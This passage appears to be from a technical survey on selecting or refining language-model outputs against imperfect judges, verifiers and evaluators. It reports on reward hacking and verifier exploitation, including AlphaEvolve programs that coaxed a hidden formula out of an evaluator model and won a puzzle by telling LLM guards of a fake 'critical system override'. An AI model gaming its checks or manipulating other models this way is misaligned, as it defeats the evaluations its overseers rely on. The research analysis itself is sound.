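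### Grading the winners again as n grows

*Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges on the work of research agents and found them less accurate at picking a verified answer over four to seven flawed alternatives than at scoring a single pair. Some drop is expected, because a judge that is right on 80% of pairs, with independent errors, would rank the verified answer above all five alternatives only 33% of the time.

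Zhou measured how the gap between a judge's acceptance rate and the true pass rate changes with n. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent programming problems and judged them itself, without a reference solution. At n = 1, it accepted about 47% of the programs, and 27% passed the hidden tests. At n = 16, it accepted about 88% of the selected programs, but only 29% passed, so the gap grew from 20 to 59 percentage points.

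The growing gap is the winner's curse. The flat pass rate is more informative but has two possible causes. The judge may be poor at telling good programs from bad ones, or the 16 programs for a given problem may nearly all pass or nearly all fail, in which case even a perfect judge would help little. The second cause probably played a part, because in a separate test of single programs the same judge accepted 88% of working programs but 45% of faulty ones.

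Other judges graded the same 1,920 programs, and prompt wording affected the results as much as the choice of judge did. At n = 16, Llama-3.1-8B's acceptance rate was 0.11 below the true pass rate under a strict instruction and 0.72 above it under a lenient one. Zhou also had the judge write its own solution before grading. This cut the gap at n = 16 from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but raised it from 0.59 to 0.64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

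Zhang and colleagues got a much better result on medical and scientific questions. Their judges, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, chose among 4 to 40 answers, and a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the selected answers. Selection beat a single answer in all 32 settings. The average gain rose from 7.8 points at n = 4 to 17.2 at n = 40, with no sign of a decline.

The rubrics probably explain much of the difference. Zhang and colleagues' judges had a list of what a good answer to each question should contain, while Zhou's had only the problem and the program. The final grader used rubrics too, so the judges could select for exactly what would earn points later. GPT-OSS-120B also belongs to the same family as one of the judges, so any error they share would count as a gain. The test stops at n = 40, where the KL divergence is at most 2.7 nats, so it doesn't show what happens under much stronger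 selection.

### Rewriting an answer to suit the judge

Iterative self-refinement is another way of optimizing against a judge, and human grades are available for it. A judge grades an answer and writes comments, a model rewrites the answer to address them, and the cycle repeats. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) explains that best-of-n selection changes how likely each possible output is, whereas a critique changes the output itself. Comments can therefore lead to text that the model would almost never have written from the prompt alone.

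Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, started with 23 college application essays written by people. One model played both author and judge, with separate instructions for each role. The judge graded each draft from 1 to 10 for grammar, depth, detail and style, gave an overall grade and suggested changes. The author then revised the essay, and the process ran for five rounds. Pan and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and varied whether each role saw one or three previous rounds.

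Twenty-three hired annotators with a humanities background used the same rubric. Three of them graded each draft, and none saw two drafts from the same sequence.

As the judge, GPT-3.5 gave the original essays grades similar to the annotators'. Its grades then rose well above the human ones and stayed high, while the human grades fell in the last round. The judge's and the human grades both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. On the other criteria, the human grades levelled off after one round or declined in the last few. GPT-4 also graded its essays more generously than people did, but the human grades improved in the later rounds.

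Pan and colleagues suggest that because the same model writes and judges the essays, it exploits the same shortcuts in both roles and converges on essays that it misjudges. But they also had the same model grade each GPT-3.5 draft without access to the earlier conversation, and its grades stayed close to the human ones. If the essays exploited a weakness in the model, this second judge should have overrated them too, so the inflated grades seem to depend on the conversation.

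The gap was clear when author and judge saw the same number of past rounds, and larger when both saw three rounds instead of one. When one saw more rounds than the other, the gap was not statistically significant, but 23 essays per condition are too few to establish that it vanished. It is also unclear why a mismatch would help. Grading each draft in a fresh conversation is still an easy precaution.

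Switching to a different judge may not be enough to catch a model's errors after it has been trained on a judge's verdicts. Zhou trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on its own verdicts about its answers to grade-school arithmetic problems. Its acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed near 20%. Llama and Gemma judges also accepted more of the wrong answers than before, because the errors themselves had become more convincing.

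Zhang and colleagues tested a single round of revision. The judge saw the rubric and chose one to three kinds of improvement from a fixed list of eight. A second call to the judge, without the rubric, turned these into written advice. Scores from GPT-OSS-120B rose in all eight settings, by between 1.1 and 22.8 points, and the larger judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, always produced the stronger gains. This agrees with the human grades for GPT-3.5, which improved most in the first round, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test the later rounds, in which those grades fell.

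It also compares the revised answer only with the original. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* sets a harder standard. The model revises one answer nine times, and the judge picks the best of the ten versions. To be worthwhile, this procedure has to beat the judge's pick from ten independent samples.

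## Search guided by verifiers that make mistakes

Most of the experiments so far applied a score once, to finished answers. A verifier can also steer a model while it writes an answer, or rate thousands of successive versions of a program. These methods find correct answers that plain sampling would miss, but they give the verifier's mistakes more chances to affect the result.

### Three search designs

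The simplest design is best-of-n with a verifier that scores finished solutions. Cobbe and colleagues used it on grade-school math with 100 solutions per problem, and a model with 6 billion parameters slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters that answered once. A large answering model with a small verifier did much better than a small answering model with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues took this as a sign that verifiers often rely on coarse clues and don't check the reasoning thoroughly.

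Beam search uses the verifier on partial solutions, so it needs a process reward model. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, trained one without human labels. They had the answering model continue from each step of a solution and used the results to estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from that step. With a budget of 16 and a beam width of 4, their search works as follows.

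1. Sample 16 versions of the first step.
2. Score each one with the process reward model.
3. Keep the four with the highest scores.
4. Sample four versions of the next step for each survivor, which makes 16 partial solutions again.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the solutions are complete, or for at most 40 rounds.
6. Add up the scores of finished solutions that reach the same final answer, and return the answer with the largest total.

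Snell and colleagues also tested lookahead search, in which the model writes up to k further steps before the verifier scores a candidate. The outcome should be easier to predict from this later point in the solution, but each candidate takes k + 1 times as much compute.

Evolutionary search improves a computer program over many generations. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses it to look for mathematical objects with extreme properties, such as dense packings. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes the search loop.

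1. A user writes an evaluator, which runs a candidate program and gives it a numerical score, and supplies a few simple starting programs.
2. AlphaEvolve puts some of the better-scoring programs into a prompt and has a language model write modified versions.
3. The evaluator runs and scores the new programs.
4. The higher-scoring ones become the basis for the next generation.

In the mode that Georgiev and colleagues used most, each program is a search method. It gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and it is scored by the best object it finds. One call to the language model can therefore result in millions of objects being tested. AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands of model samples, while its predecessor FunSearch used millions.

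### Why selecting at every step is stronger

If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each step right 70% of the time, only 2.8% of complete solutions are right throughout, and a batch of 16 contains at least one 37% of the time. Beam search with an accurate process reward model would succeed almost every time while generating the same 160 steps, because it needs only a few correct steps among the 16 candidates in each round.

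Search amplifies the verifier's mistakes in the same way. Suppose 10% of the steps the model writes are empty, such as restatements of the previous line. The verifier gives a bonus for each empty step and rates all other steps equally.

| Method | Steps written | Average number of empty steps in the chosen ten-step solution |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 10 | 1.0 |
| Best-of-16 | 160 | 2.9 |
| Beam search, budget 16, width 4 | 160 | 6.3 |

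Best-of-16 can select a solution with many empty steps only if one of its 16 samples happens to contain them. Beam search can accumulate empty steps one at a time, because each extra one moves a partial solution up the ranking, where it supplies more of the next round's candidates.

Best-of-16 can make an answer at most 16 times as likely as it was under the base model. Beam search has a much higher limit because each filtering round can multiply the probability of a partial solution by up to four. Nine such rounds and a final choice among 16 can make a ten-step solution up to 4⁹ × 16, or about 4.2 million, times as likely. Actual searches stay well below this limit when the candidates in a round are similar or have nearly the same score.

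Evolutionary search has no comparable limit. The language model's prompt includes earlier high-scoring programs, and the programs it writes construct objects that it might never write directly. KL divergence from the base distribution is therefore a poor measure of selection strength, which depends on how many objects the evaluator scores and how many generations of programs build on earlier high-scoring ones.

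### The arithmetic of sampling until a verifier accepts

A verifier that only accepts or rejects allows an even simpler procedure, in which a program keeps sampling until the verifier accepts an answer. Let p be the share of the model's answers that are correct. Suppose the verifier accepts every correct answer and a share f of the wrong ones. An accepted answer is then correct with probability

$$c = \frac{p}{p + f(1-p)}$$

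With f = 5%, the results are as follows.

| Share of correct answers, p | Average attempts until acceptance | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 95% |
| 20% | 4.2 | 83% |
| 5% | 10.3 | 51% |
| 1% | 16.8 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 19.6 | 2% |

The formula does not include the number of attempts allowed. With more attempts, the verifier is more likely to accept something, but an accepted answer is no more likely to be correct. At p = 0.1%, a thousand samples contain on average one correct answer and 50 wrong ones that the verifier would also accept, and the program cannot distinguish them.

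When the verifier accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is correct rise by a factor of 1/f, which is 20 here. To get 99% correct answers at p = 0.1%, the verifier would have to accept only about one wrong answer in 100,000. A second check with the same error rate would multiply the odds by another 20 only if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. Zhou's three judges approved the same faulty programs far more often than independent judges would have.

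Rejecting correct answers also lowers the accuracy ceiling. If the verifier above rejects half of the correct answers, the share of accepted answers that are correct falls from 51% to 34% at p = 5%. If a verifier never accepts a wrong answer, rejecting correct ones only increases the number of samples needed.

### When accuracy levels off and when it falls

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) distinguishes ranking, which picks the best of several answers, from verification, which accepts or rejects each answer independently. This difference determines how the methods perform at large sampling budgets.

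With a pass-or-fail verifier, the program stops at the first accepted answer. If a is the chance that the verifier accepts a single sample, the chance of a correct answer within K attempts is

$$c\,\bigl(1 - (1-a)^K\bigr)$$

This rises with K and levels off at c. With a graded score, the program keeps searching after it has found a correct answer and drops that answer if a wrong one scores higher. Accuracy can then fall, under the same conditions as in best-of-n generally.

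Pass-or-fail verification can also do harm if a wrong answer is worse than no answer. Suppose half the questions are easy (p = 50%) and half are hard (p = 0.1%), and the verifier again accepts 5% of wrong answers. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one or four points, and a question with no accepted answer scores zero.

| Attempts allowed | Correct | Wrong | Average points, wrong answer costs 1 | Average points, wrong answer costs 4 |
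|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 4% | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 37% | 7% | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 45% | 12% | 0.34 | −0.01 |
| 10 | 48% | 22% | 0.26 | −0.41 |
| 100 | 49% | 51% | −0.03 | −1.56 |

Accuracy never falls in this table, but the average points do. The easy questions get their answers in the first few attempts, so later attempts go almost entirely to hard questions, where nearly every accepted answer is wrong. On a single question with a fixed p, more attempts either always help on average or always hurt, so the average points can peak only when there is a mixture of questions.

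### Mathematics verifiers in 2021

Cobbe and colleagues varied the number of solutions that their 6-billion-parameter verifier ranked for each problem. Accuracy rose up to 400 solutions and then began to fall, which they attributed to a growing risk of finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". The best-of-n formula gives a KL divergence of at most 5.0 nats for 400 samples. The researchers used 100 solutions for most tests because that number captured most of the benefit with modest computation.

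This curve has an advantage over the ones from Gao and colleagues because it uses the known answer to each problem as the measure of true quality, rather than another reward model that might share the verifier's weaknesses. But the test, like the verifier's training labels, checked only the final number, so the experiment can't show whether selection also favoured bad reasoning.

The verifier's training method affected how well it generalized. A verifier that made a single prediction at the end of each solution soon overfitted its training data. One that made a prediction after every token improved more slowly at first but ended up better and was still improving late in training.

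### Beam search against a process reward model in 2024

Snell and colleagues tested their search methods on 500 competition-level mathematics problems, using a version of Google's PaLM 2 model and budgets of up to 256 solutions. At small budgets, beam search clearly beat best-of-n. Its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and at large budgets it often did worse. Lookahead search generally did worse than the other methods at the same budget.

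They then divided the problems into five levels according to how often the model solved them in a single attempt.

| Difficulty for the model | Beam search compared with best-of-n as the budget grew from 4 to 256 |
|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 (easiest) | Beam search got worse, best-of-n did not |
| Levels 3 and 4 | Beam search was consistently better |
| Level 5 (hardest) | Neither made much progress |

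According to Snell and colleagues, on easy problems the model is often right without help, so stronger search mostly amplifies false clues the verifier has learned. On harder problems, the model seldom produces a complete correct solution, and guiding it as it writes makes one more likely.

Some solutions found by search support this explanation because they show signs of exploitation. Some ended in repetitive steps that added almost no information, and others had only one or two steps. The evidence is weaker for lookahead search, because Snell and colleagues also mention its extra computation as a likely reason for its poor results. A method that computes k + 1 steps per candidate would fall behind other methods given the same amount of computation, even if the verifier had no flaws.

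The way the final answer was chosen may also be a factor. Both methods added up the scores of solutions with the same answer, which helps most when the solutions are independent. The final solutions from a beam search often share early steps, so a mistake in one of those steps can appear in many of them and give a wrong answer a high total score. The experiment did not separate this effect from flaws in the process reward model.

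A verifier can also be easy to exploit because a different model wrote its training data. Snell and colleagues first trained a process reward model on a public set of GPT-4 solutions with human labels for each step. Even best-of-n easily exploited it when PaLM 2 wrote the answers. They suspected that the two models' solutions were too different, so they made their own training data from PaLM 2's solutions.

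They also chose the best search settings separately for each difficulty level. This nearly beat best-of-n with a quarter of the computation, for example 16 solutions instead of 64. But estimating the difficulty took 2,048 samples per problem, which the comparison did not count.

### Unit tests that miss bugs in 2024

Stroebl and colleagues studied the pass-or-fail case with real programs. HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short programming tasks with a few unit tests each, and HumanEval+ and MBPP+ extend them with many more tests. They used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests as the measure of true quality. From each model, they drew at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task.

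They first estimated each model's accuracy ceiling, the level at which its curve would flatten with unlimited attempts. Weaker models had lower ceilings. Several ceilings were below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no number of samples from those models could match it with these tests.

Stroebl and colleagues suggest that weaker models write more fragile programs because they understand the tasks less well. By the arithmetic above, weaker models would have lower ceilings even if their mistakes were no harder to detect. If the tests accept 5% of wrong programs from any model, 99% of accepted programs are correct for a model with p = 80%, compared with 83% for one with p = 20%. Both fragile programs and a lower p may contribute to the lower ceilings.

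They then scored every budget up to 200 attempts, giving one point for each correct program and subtracting 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points for each wrong program that passed. With a penalty of 4, the best budget was five attempts or fewer for all four models, which came from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. When the penalty was high enough, the best choice was not to attempt the task. The share of wrong programs among the accepted ones rose with the budget because most tasks were either easy or very hard, much like the mixture in the table of points.

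The rise was steep for Llama 3.1 70B but gradual for the Code Llama and Command models, whose best budgets could be much larger when the penalty was low. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference. A best budget exists and is often small, but these results don't establish that a budget of five is good in general.

The wrong programs that passed had ordinary bugs. A function meant to return the positive numbers in a list converted decimals to whole numbers, which the original tests missed because they included only whole numbers. Other programs failed on an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs. Sampling exploited these gaps in the tests even though no program was designed to do so. These programs were also less readable than the correct ones, so better tests would probably have improved readability as well as correctness.

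### Results from 2025 and 2026

Whether search can make a weak model outperform a strong one depends heavily on the verifier. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model outperformed a 405-billion-parameter model on 500 competition problems when the search strategy suited the model, the process reward model and the difficulty of the problem. This is consistent with the ceilings that Stroebl and colleagues found, because they kept one set of tests fixed for each benchmark, and a verifier that makes fewer mistakes raises the ceiling for every model. The 2025 results are also consistent with Snell and colleagues' conclusion that no single search strategy is best everywhere.

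Unit tests also had gaps in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software projects. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 audit by Rajan in which the tests for 28.5% of tasks accepted at least one incorrect patch. On those tasks, search can find an incorrect patch that passes the tests. The figure is a share of tasks, not patches, so it can't be used as f in the formula.

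Arunkumar and colleagues studied verifiers for explanations. In their setup, a program allows or blocks an agent's action based on ten features of the situation, and a model has to explain the decision by naming the features that caused it. The program is small enough to check exhaustively, so they could compute the true score of any explanation. They measured how often each of several flawed verifiers preferred the worse of two explanations.

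| Verifier | How often it preferred the worse explanation |
|---|---|
| Checks only that the explanation states the right decision | 50.4% |
| Checks that the named features are enough to determine the decision | 20.8% |
| Misreads each feature at random 5% of the time | 4.3% |

A verifier that checks only the decision is no better than a coin toss at choosing between explanations, just as checking only the final number does not test the reasoning. The second verifier never lowers the score for naming extra features. Reinforcement learning against it raised the verifier's score to 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. In one late explanation, the model named eight features when three determined the decision.

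The damage occurred in training, and Arunkumar and colleagues did not run a test-time search. Their error rates still matter for search, because a program that selects by score makes the same comparisons. But they measured these rates on explanations they constructed to cover a range of flaws, so the rates on a model's own samples could be lower or higher.

Search over partial answers also needs early, frequent verdicts, which may be the hardest to get right. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 150 verifiers for robots and found that verdicts become less trustworthy as they come earlier, come more often and take fewer resources to produce. A human who watches a finished task can usually tell whether it succeeded, but the accuracy of a learned model that scores each moment depends on how well the model generalizes. The robot that chose among simulated movements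 up to 40 times in one episode had this problem.

### How evolutionary search exploited its evaluators

Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of them and matched it for 36. The researchers also observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search found flaws in the evaluator instead of solutions.

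The mathematician Paul Erdős asked whether a convex polygon can exist in which every vertex has at least four other vertices at the same distance from it. According to a first-person account in neonvagabond.xyz's *math discovery at scale*, the first checker was too lenient about distances that were only approximately equal, and AlphaEvolve exploited this. The researchers noticed the flaw when they saw constructions that scored well but weren't what they were looking for.

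Such a checker fails on a simple example. Replacing each corner of an equilateral triangle with four vertices that lie within a thousandth of a side length of one another gives a polygon in which every vertex has four others at almost the same distance, namely the four at another corner. This polygon passes any check with a tolerance of a thousandth of a side length, but it does not help answer the question Erdős asked.

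Georgiev and colleagues repaired the score by rescaling each polygon to a fixed diameter and dividing the error in the distances by the square of the shortest side. With a shortest side of 0.001, this makes the error a million times larger, so bunching vertices together no longer helps. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which every vertex had three others at the same distance from it, which mathematicians had already achieved, but none with four.

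Another flaw came from a language model inside the evaluator. The task was to write a program that identifies a hidden function. The program earned 1,000 points for each correct guess. It lost 1 point each time it looked up the function's value at a chosen input, and 10 points each time it asked a simple question of a language model that had access to the function. Each evaluation used about a hundred hidden functions, so the researchers could afford only a very cheap model. They instructed it not to reveal the function, but some questions led it to include the formula in its reply. Among the best programs, the score then depended on how quickly they got the model to reveal the formula.

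Here the researchers stopped the leak by accepting only "yes" or "no" and treating any other reply as "yes". The change also showed that the cheap model often answered hard questions wrongly. The resulting programs did better than programs without access to a language model, but were less reliable than the researchers had hoped.

A flawed evaluator can also drive search toward exploits by scoring a good solution too low. In one logic puzzle, AlphaEvolve searched for programs that question guards, some of whom might lie, to find the door with a $110 prize. It soon found a strategy that wins every time if the guards follow their rules, but the strategy averaged only $83 because the cheap language models playing the guards got confused by the questions. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. Later programs raised it further by manipulating the guards. Telling them that a system error required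 truthful answers brought the average to $103, and announcing a critical system override brought it to the full $110.

Search could also exploit numerical rounding errors. When Georgiev and colleagues looked for seven cylinders of equal radius that all touch one another, they required every contact to lie inside a fixed cube so that search could not use nearly parallel cylinders to exploit these errors. In a problem about convex polygons among scattered points, they gave the worst possible score to any arrangement with two points too close together or three points almost on a line.

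The researchers found that a score that improves gradually often guides evolution better than one that only counts successes. For the cylinders, they scored how far each pair was from touching instead of counting the pairs that touched. But a gradual score gives partial credit to near misses, which had misled the polygon checker. One way to reduce this risk is to use a gradual score during search and an exact test on the final result.

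### What exact checkers leave open

A proof checker is a program that confirms every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. Barring bugs in the checker, f is zero and every accepted proof is valid, however many attempts it took. The search can still require a lot of computation. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, a 95% chance of success takes about 3,000 attempts, and if the model never writes a valid proof, no number of attempts is enough.

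Many results also can't be formally proved automatically. AlphaEvolve, for example, searched for small sets of points that contain a line in every direction, in spaces with finitely many points. In three dimensions, it found a general construction, and another Google system, Deep Think, derived a formula for its size and a proof. The researchers compared the formula with the actual sizes in several cases, and a third system, AlphaProof, translated one such proof into Lean. In four dimensions, the proof used more advanced mathematics that AlphaProof couldn't handle, and there was no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes, so the researchers had to check the proof by hand.

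An exact check of an example does not prove a general claim. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) uses AlphaEvolve to find constructions that a program can check, and leaves mathematicians to prove that a pattern seen in the tested cases always holds. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) presents a benchmark of problems that are hard to solve but whose answers a deterministic program can check. Such a program removes random error from the verdict, but someone still has to decide what it should test.

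Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve on a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They asked for a program that tiles a square grid of any size with as few rectangles as possible, but scored it only on grids whose side length is a perfect square. AlphaEvolve found optimal tilings for all of those sizes. On other sizes, the program they plotted was only sometimes optimal. Every score was exact, but the scoring did not reward solving the general problem.

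A formal statement can likewise differ from the claim its author meant. Search makes this more serious, because a mistaken statement is sometimes much easier to prove than the intended one. Suppose 5 of 100 formal statements contain a mistake that makes them easy to prove, and search proves 90% of these but only 5% of the other 95. On average, it then produces 4.5 proofs of mistaken statements and 4.75 proofs of intended ones, so almost half of the accepted proofs establish the wrong thing. The checker has made no error, and only someone who compares the statements with the original problems would notice.

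## Majority voting compared with reward-model reranking

Majority voting needs no external score, while reranking (best-of-n with a reward model or learned verifier) relies on one. Which works better depends on whether the model's common mistakes or errors in the score lead to more wrong answers.

### How voting works

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed the method for questions with short, definite answers.

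1. Prompt the model to reason step by step before it answers.
2. Sample n responses at a temperature above zero.
3. Extract the final answer from each response and ignore the reasoning.
4. Return the answer that occurs most often.

Majority voting chooses the answer with the most votes, even if it doesn't get more than half. In one example, Henry rides 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far apart the stops are. At temperature zero, Google's PaLM-540B model answered 40 because it ignored the second stop. Two sampled responses reached the correct answer, 25, by different routes. The method relies on different lines of correct reasoning reaching the same answer while mistakes lead to a variety of answers.

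Free-form text needs an extension, because two essays almost never match and each would get one vote. Wang, Wei and colleagues suggest a measure of agreement, such as whether two responses contradict each other. A program can then return the response y_i with the largest total agreement

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} s(y_i, y_j)$$

where s is the measure. Ordinary voting is the case in which s is 1 for responses with the same final answer and 0 for all others. Another extension, universal self-consistency, shows the model all its samples and asks it to pick the most coherent one, as *The Majority is not always right* (2025) describes. The survey *LLM Post-Training* (2025) mentions summarization and open-ended question answering as uses for such extensions. Each extension adds a component that can make mistakes. A measure based on shared words favours stock phrasing, and a model that picks among its own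 samples is a judge, with a judge's biases.

### A proxy with a ceiling

Voting also optimizes a proxy score, the share of samples that give a given answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a deep learning textbook, describes self-consistency as a weak verifier built from the model's own distribution.

As n grows, the vote shares approach the model's probabilities, and the vote converges to the most common answer. If that answer has probability p, the KL divergence over final answers levels off at ln(1/p). For p = 0.40 that is 0.92 nats, about what the best-of-n formula gives for n = 6. Reranking converges to the highest-scoring answer, which may be very rare. If its probability is 0.01, the KL divergence rises to 4.6 nats.

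*Best-of-∞* (2025) studies this large-n limit of voting and approximates it by sampling adaptively, so that the number of samples varies from question to question. How many samples a question needs depends on how close the leading answers are. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) proves that if the most common answer has probability p₁ and the others have p₂, p₃ and so on, n votes select it with probability at least

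$$1 - \sum_{k \ge 2} e^{-n\left(\sqrt{p_1} - \sqrt{p_k}\right)^2}$$

If the leading answer has probability 0.60, its main rival has 0.20 and the rest is spread over rare answers, 28 votes guarantee the leading answer at least a 95% chance of winning. If the top two answers have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.35, the same guarantee takes about 1,800 votes. That figure comes from a conservative bound, and about 800 votes are enough in practice.

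### An example in which each method fails

Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.40, a common wrong answer with probability 0.35 and a rare wrong answer with probability 0.01. Its remaining samples are spread over many other answers. The reward model scores the rare wrong answer highest, the right answer next and everything else lower.

| n | Reranking returns the rare wrong answer | Reranking returns the right answer | Voting returns the right answer |
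|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 10% | 90% | 57% |
| 100 | 63% | 37% | 72% |
| 500 | over 99% | under 1% | 90% |

At n = 10, reranking is much better because the reward model orders the two common answers correctly and the rare, overrated answer seldom appears. By n = 100, voting is better. Voting improves slowly because the two common answers are close in probability, but the rare answer has almost no chance of winning a vote.

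If the first two probabilities are swapped, so that the right answer has 0.35 and the common wrong one has 0.40, voting returns the right answer 43% of the time at n = 10, 28% at n = 100 and 10% at n = 500. More samples make voting more likely to be wrong, because vote counts measure how common an answer is, not whether it is correct. An external score can distinguish a common wrong answer from the right one, and best-of-10 with the same flawed reward model still returns the right answer 89% of the time.

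### Combining votes and scores

*Weighted voting* adds up scores instead of counting heads. *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier* (2022) introduced it for cases in which most of the reasoning goes wrong in the same way and a minority gets it right. The verifier estimates the probability v_i that sample i is correct, and the program returns the answer a with the largest total

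$$V(a) = \sum_{i:\, a_i = a} v_i$$

In the swapped example, the right answer wins in the long run if its average score is more than 14% higher than the common wrong answer's. The rare wrong answer would need an average score more than 40 times the common wrong answer's to win, so a flaw in the verifier does harm only if it affects a fairly common answer.

*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that as n grows, the accuracy of weighted voting converges to a level that depends only on the language model and the reward model. It argues informally that this level is higher than for plain voting if the reward model gives correct solutions higher scores on average. That condition does not guarantee an advantage on a single question. Suppose the right answer has probability 0.40 and an average score of 0.5, one wrong answer has probability 0.35 and an average score of 0.6, and another has probability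 0.25 and an average score of 0.2. Wrong solutions average only 0.43, but the first wrong answer wins the weighted vote by 0.21 to 0.20, while plain voting would pick the right answer.

Weighted voting also needs positive weights. A reward model trained on comparisons has no natural zero, and its scores may be negative. An answer with seventy votes scored −1 each totals −70 and loses to an answer with five votes scored −2 each, which totals −10. Best-of-n does not have this problem because it uses only the order of the scores.

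Even with an exact reward model, weighted voting can fail where best-of-n succeeds. If a mediocre answer worth 0.5 makes up 90% of the samples and an excellent one worth 1 makes up 10%, the mediocre answer wins the weighted vote by 0.45 to 0.10. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves that, in the worst case, weighted voting with an exact reward model has a constant loss however many samples it uses.

*Voting among the top-ranked solutions* takes the samples the verifier scores highest and returns their most common answer. Cobbe and colleagues found that it was best to let only the top 3 to 5 vote with 100 samples per problem, and about the top 30 with 3,200. The optimal number of voters therefore grew more slowly than n, and their share of the samples fell from 3–5% to about 1%. In the example above, a vote among the top 5 of 100 returns the right answer 92% of the time, because the overrated answer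 needs at least three copies among the 100 samples to win. Reranking alone returns the right answer 37% of the time.

Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *Majority of the Bests*, rerank first and then vote. They draw many random groups of m answers from the n samples, with replacement, take the highest-scoring answer in each group, and return the one that wins the most groups. This adds almost no computation to the original sampling and scoring. They observed that when the score is imperfect, the result of best-of-n depends largely on luck. On one mathematics question, which the model solved in 30% of single attempts, reranking chose the right answer less than 80% of the time, however large n was. If reranking picks the right answer more often than any other single answer, a vote over many groups can return it almost every time.

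A group size of √n worked nearly as well as the best size found. With 500 samples, this gives groups of 22, and about a fifth of the groups include the overrated answer in the example. The right answer wins almost all of the other groups, so it wins the vote, whichever of the two common answers is more probable. This protection ends if n keeps growing. Near n = 4,800, each group has 69 answers and more than half of the groups include the overrated answer, so the overrated answer wins the vote.

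Verifiers can also steer how the samples are generated before the vote. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) generates several reasoning chains, uses a process reward model to choose among candidates for each step, and then votes on the chains' final answers. An exponent sets how much weight the verifier's scores get. In tests on 100 questions from each of three datasets, moderate exponents worked best, although the best value varied by dataset. With a fixed budget of 36, split between chains and candidates per step, 6 to 9 chains were usually best. Using fewer chains weakened the vote, while using more left fewer candidates per step, which weakened the steering.

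### Results from 2022 and 2024

Wang, Wei and colleagues compared a majority vote over 40 sampled answers with a single answer at temperature zero. On GSM8K, the grade-school math problems from Cobbe and colleagues, voting raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%, and that of the strongest GPT-3 model from 60.1% to 78.0%. A much weaker 20-billion-parameter model gained about three points, from 4.1% to 7.3%. Five or ten samples gave most of the benefit.

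They also tested ranking responses by the model's own probability for each, which gained much less than voting. Using length-adjusted probabilities as vote weights gave PaLM 74.1%, almost the same as equal votes, because the model assigned nearly the same adjusted probability to right and wrong responses. These tests show that voting beats a poor score, but they did not include a trained verifier. Their table cites Cobbe and colleagues' 55% on GSM8K with a 175-billion-parameter verifier, but the answering models were different, so the gap between 55% and 78.0% doesn't measure the difference between the two selection methods.

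Majority voting over two samples with random tie-breaking gives the same expected accuracy as taking one sample, since an answer with probability p wins with probability p² + p(1 − p) = p. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) tested this with a compressed 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 500 competition problems. Accuracy was 69.9% with one sample, 70.0% with two, 75.1% with four and 77.5% with eight.

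In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew 10,000 samples per problem from two Llama-3 models, for 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a harder set. They compared majority voting, best-of-n with a trained reward model called ArmoRM, and voting weighted by ArmoRM's scores. All three methods leveled off at around 100 samples. On MATH, the chance that the smaller model had produced at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the largest improvement by any selection method was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

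Voting has to level off here, because a rare correct answer cannot change which answer is most common. Brown and colleagues read 105 GSM8K solutions that reached the right answer, and over 90% had sound reasoning, even on problems the model seldom solved. The reward model could therefore in principle have found the rare correct answers, but it mostly failed to.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

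Comparing majority voting and reranking at the same n favours reranking, because it ignores the verifier's computation. In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) gave both methods the same total computation budget. Llama-3.1-8B wrote solutions to 128 MATH problems, and a version fine-tuned as a verifier wrote out a check of each solution before giving a verdict. Averaging over 32 checks made the verdict more accurate, but each check could be twice as long as a solution, so writing and checking one solution could take as much computation as writing 65 solutions.

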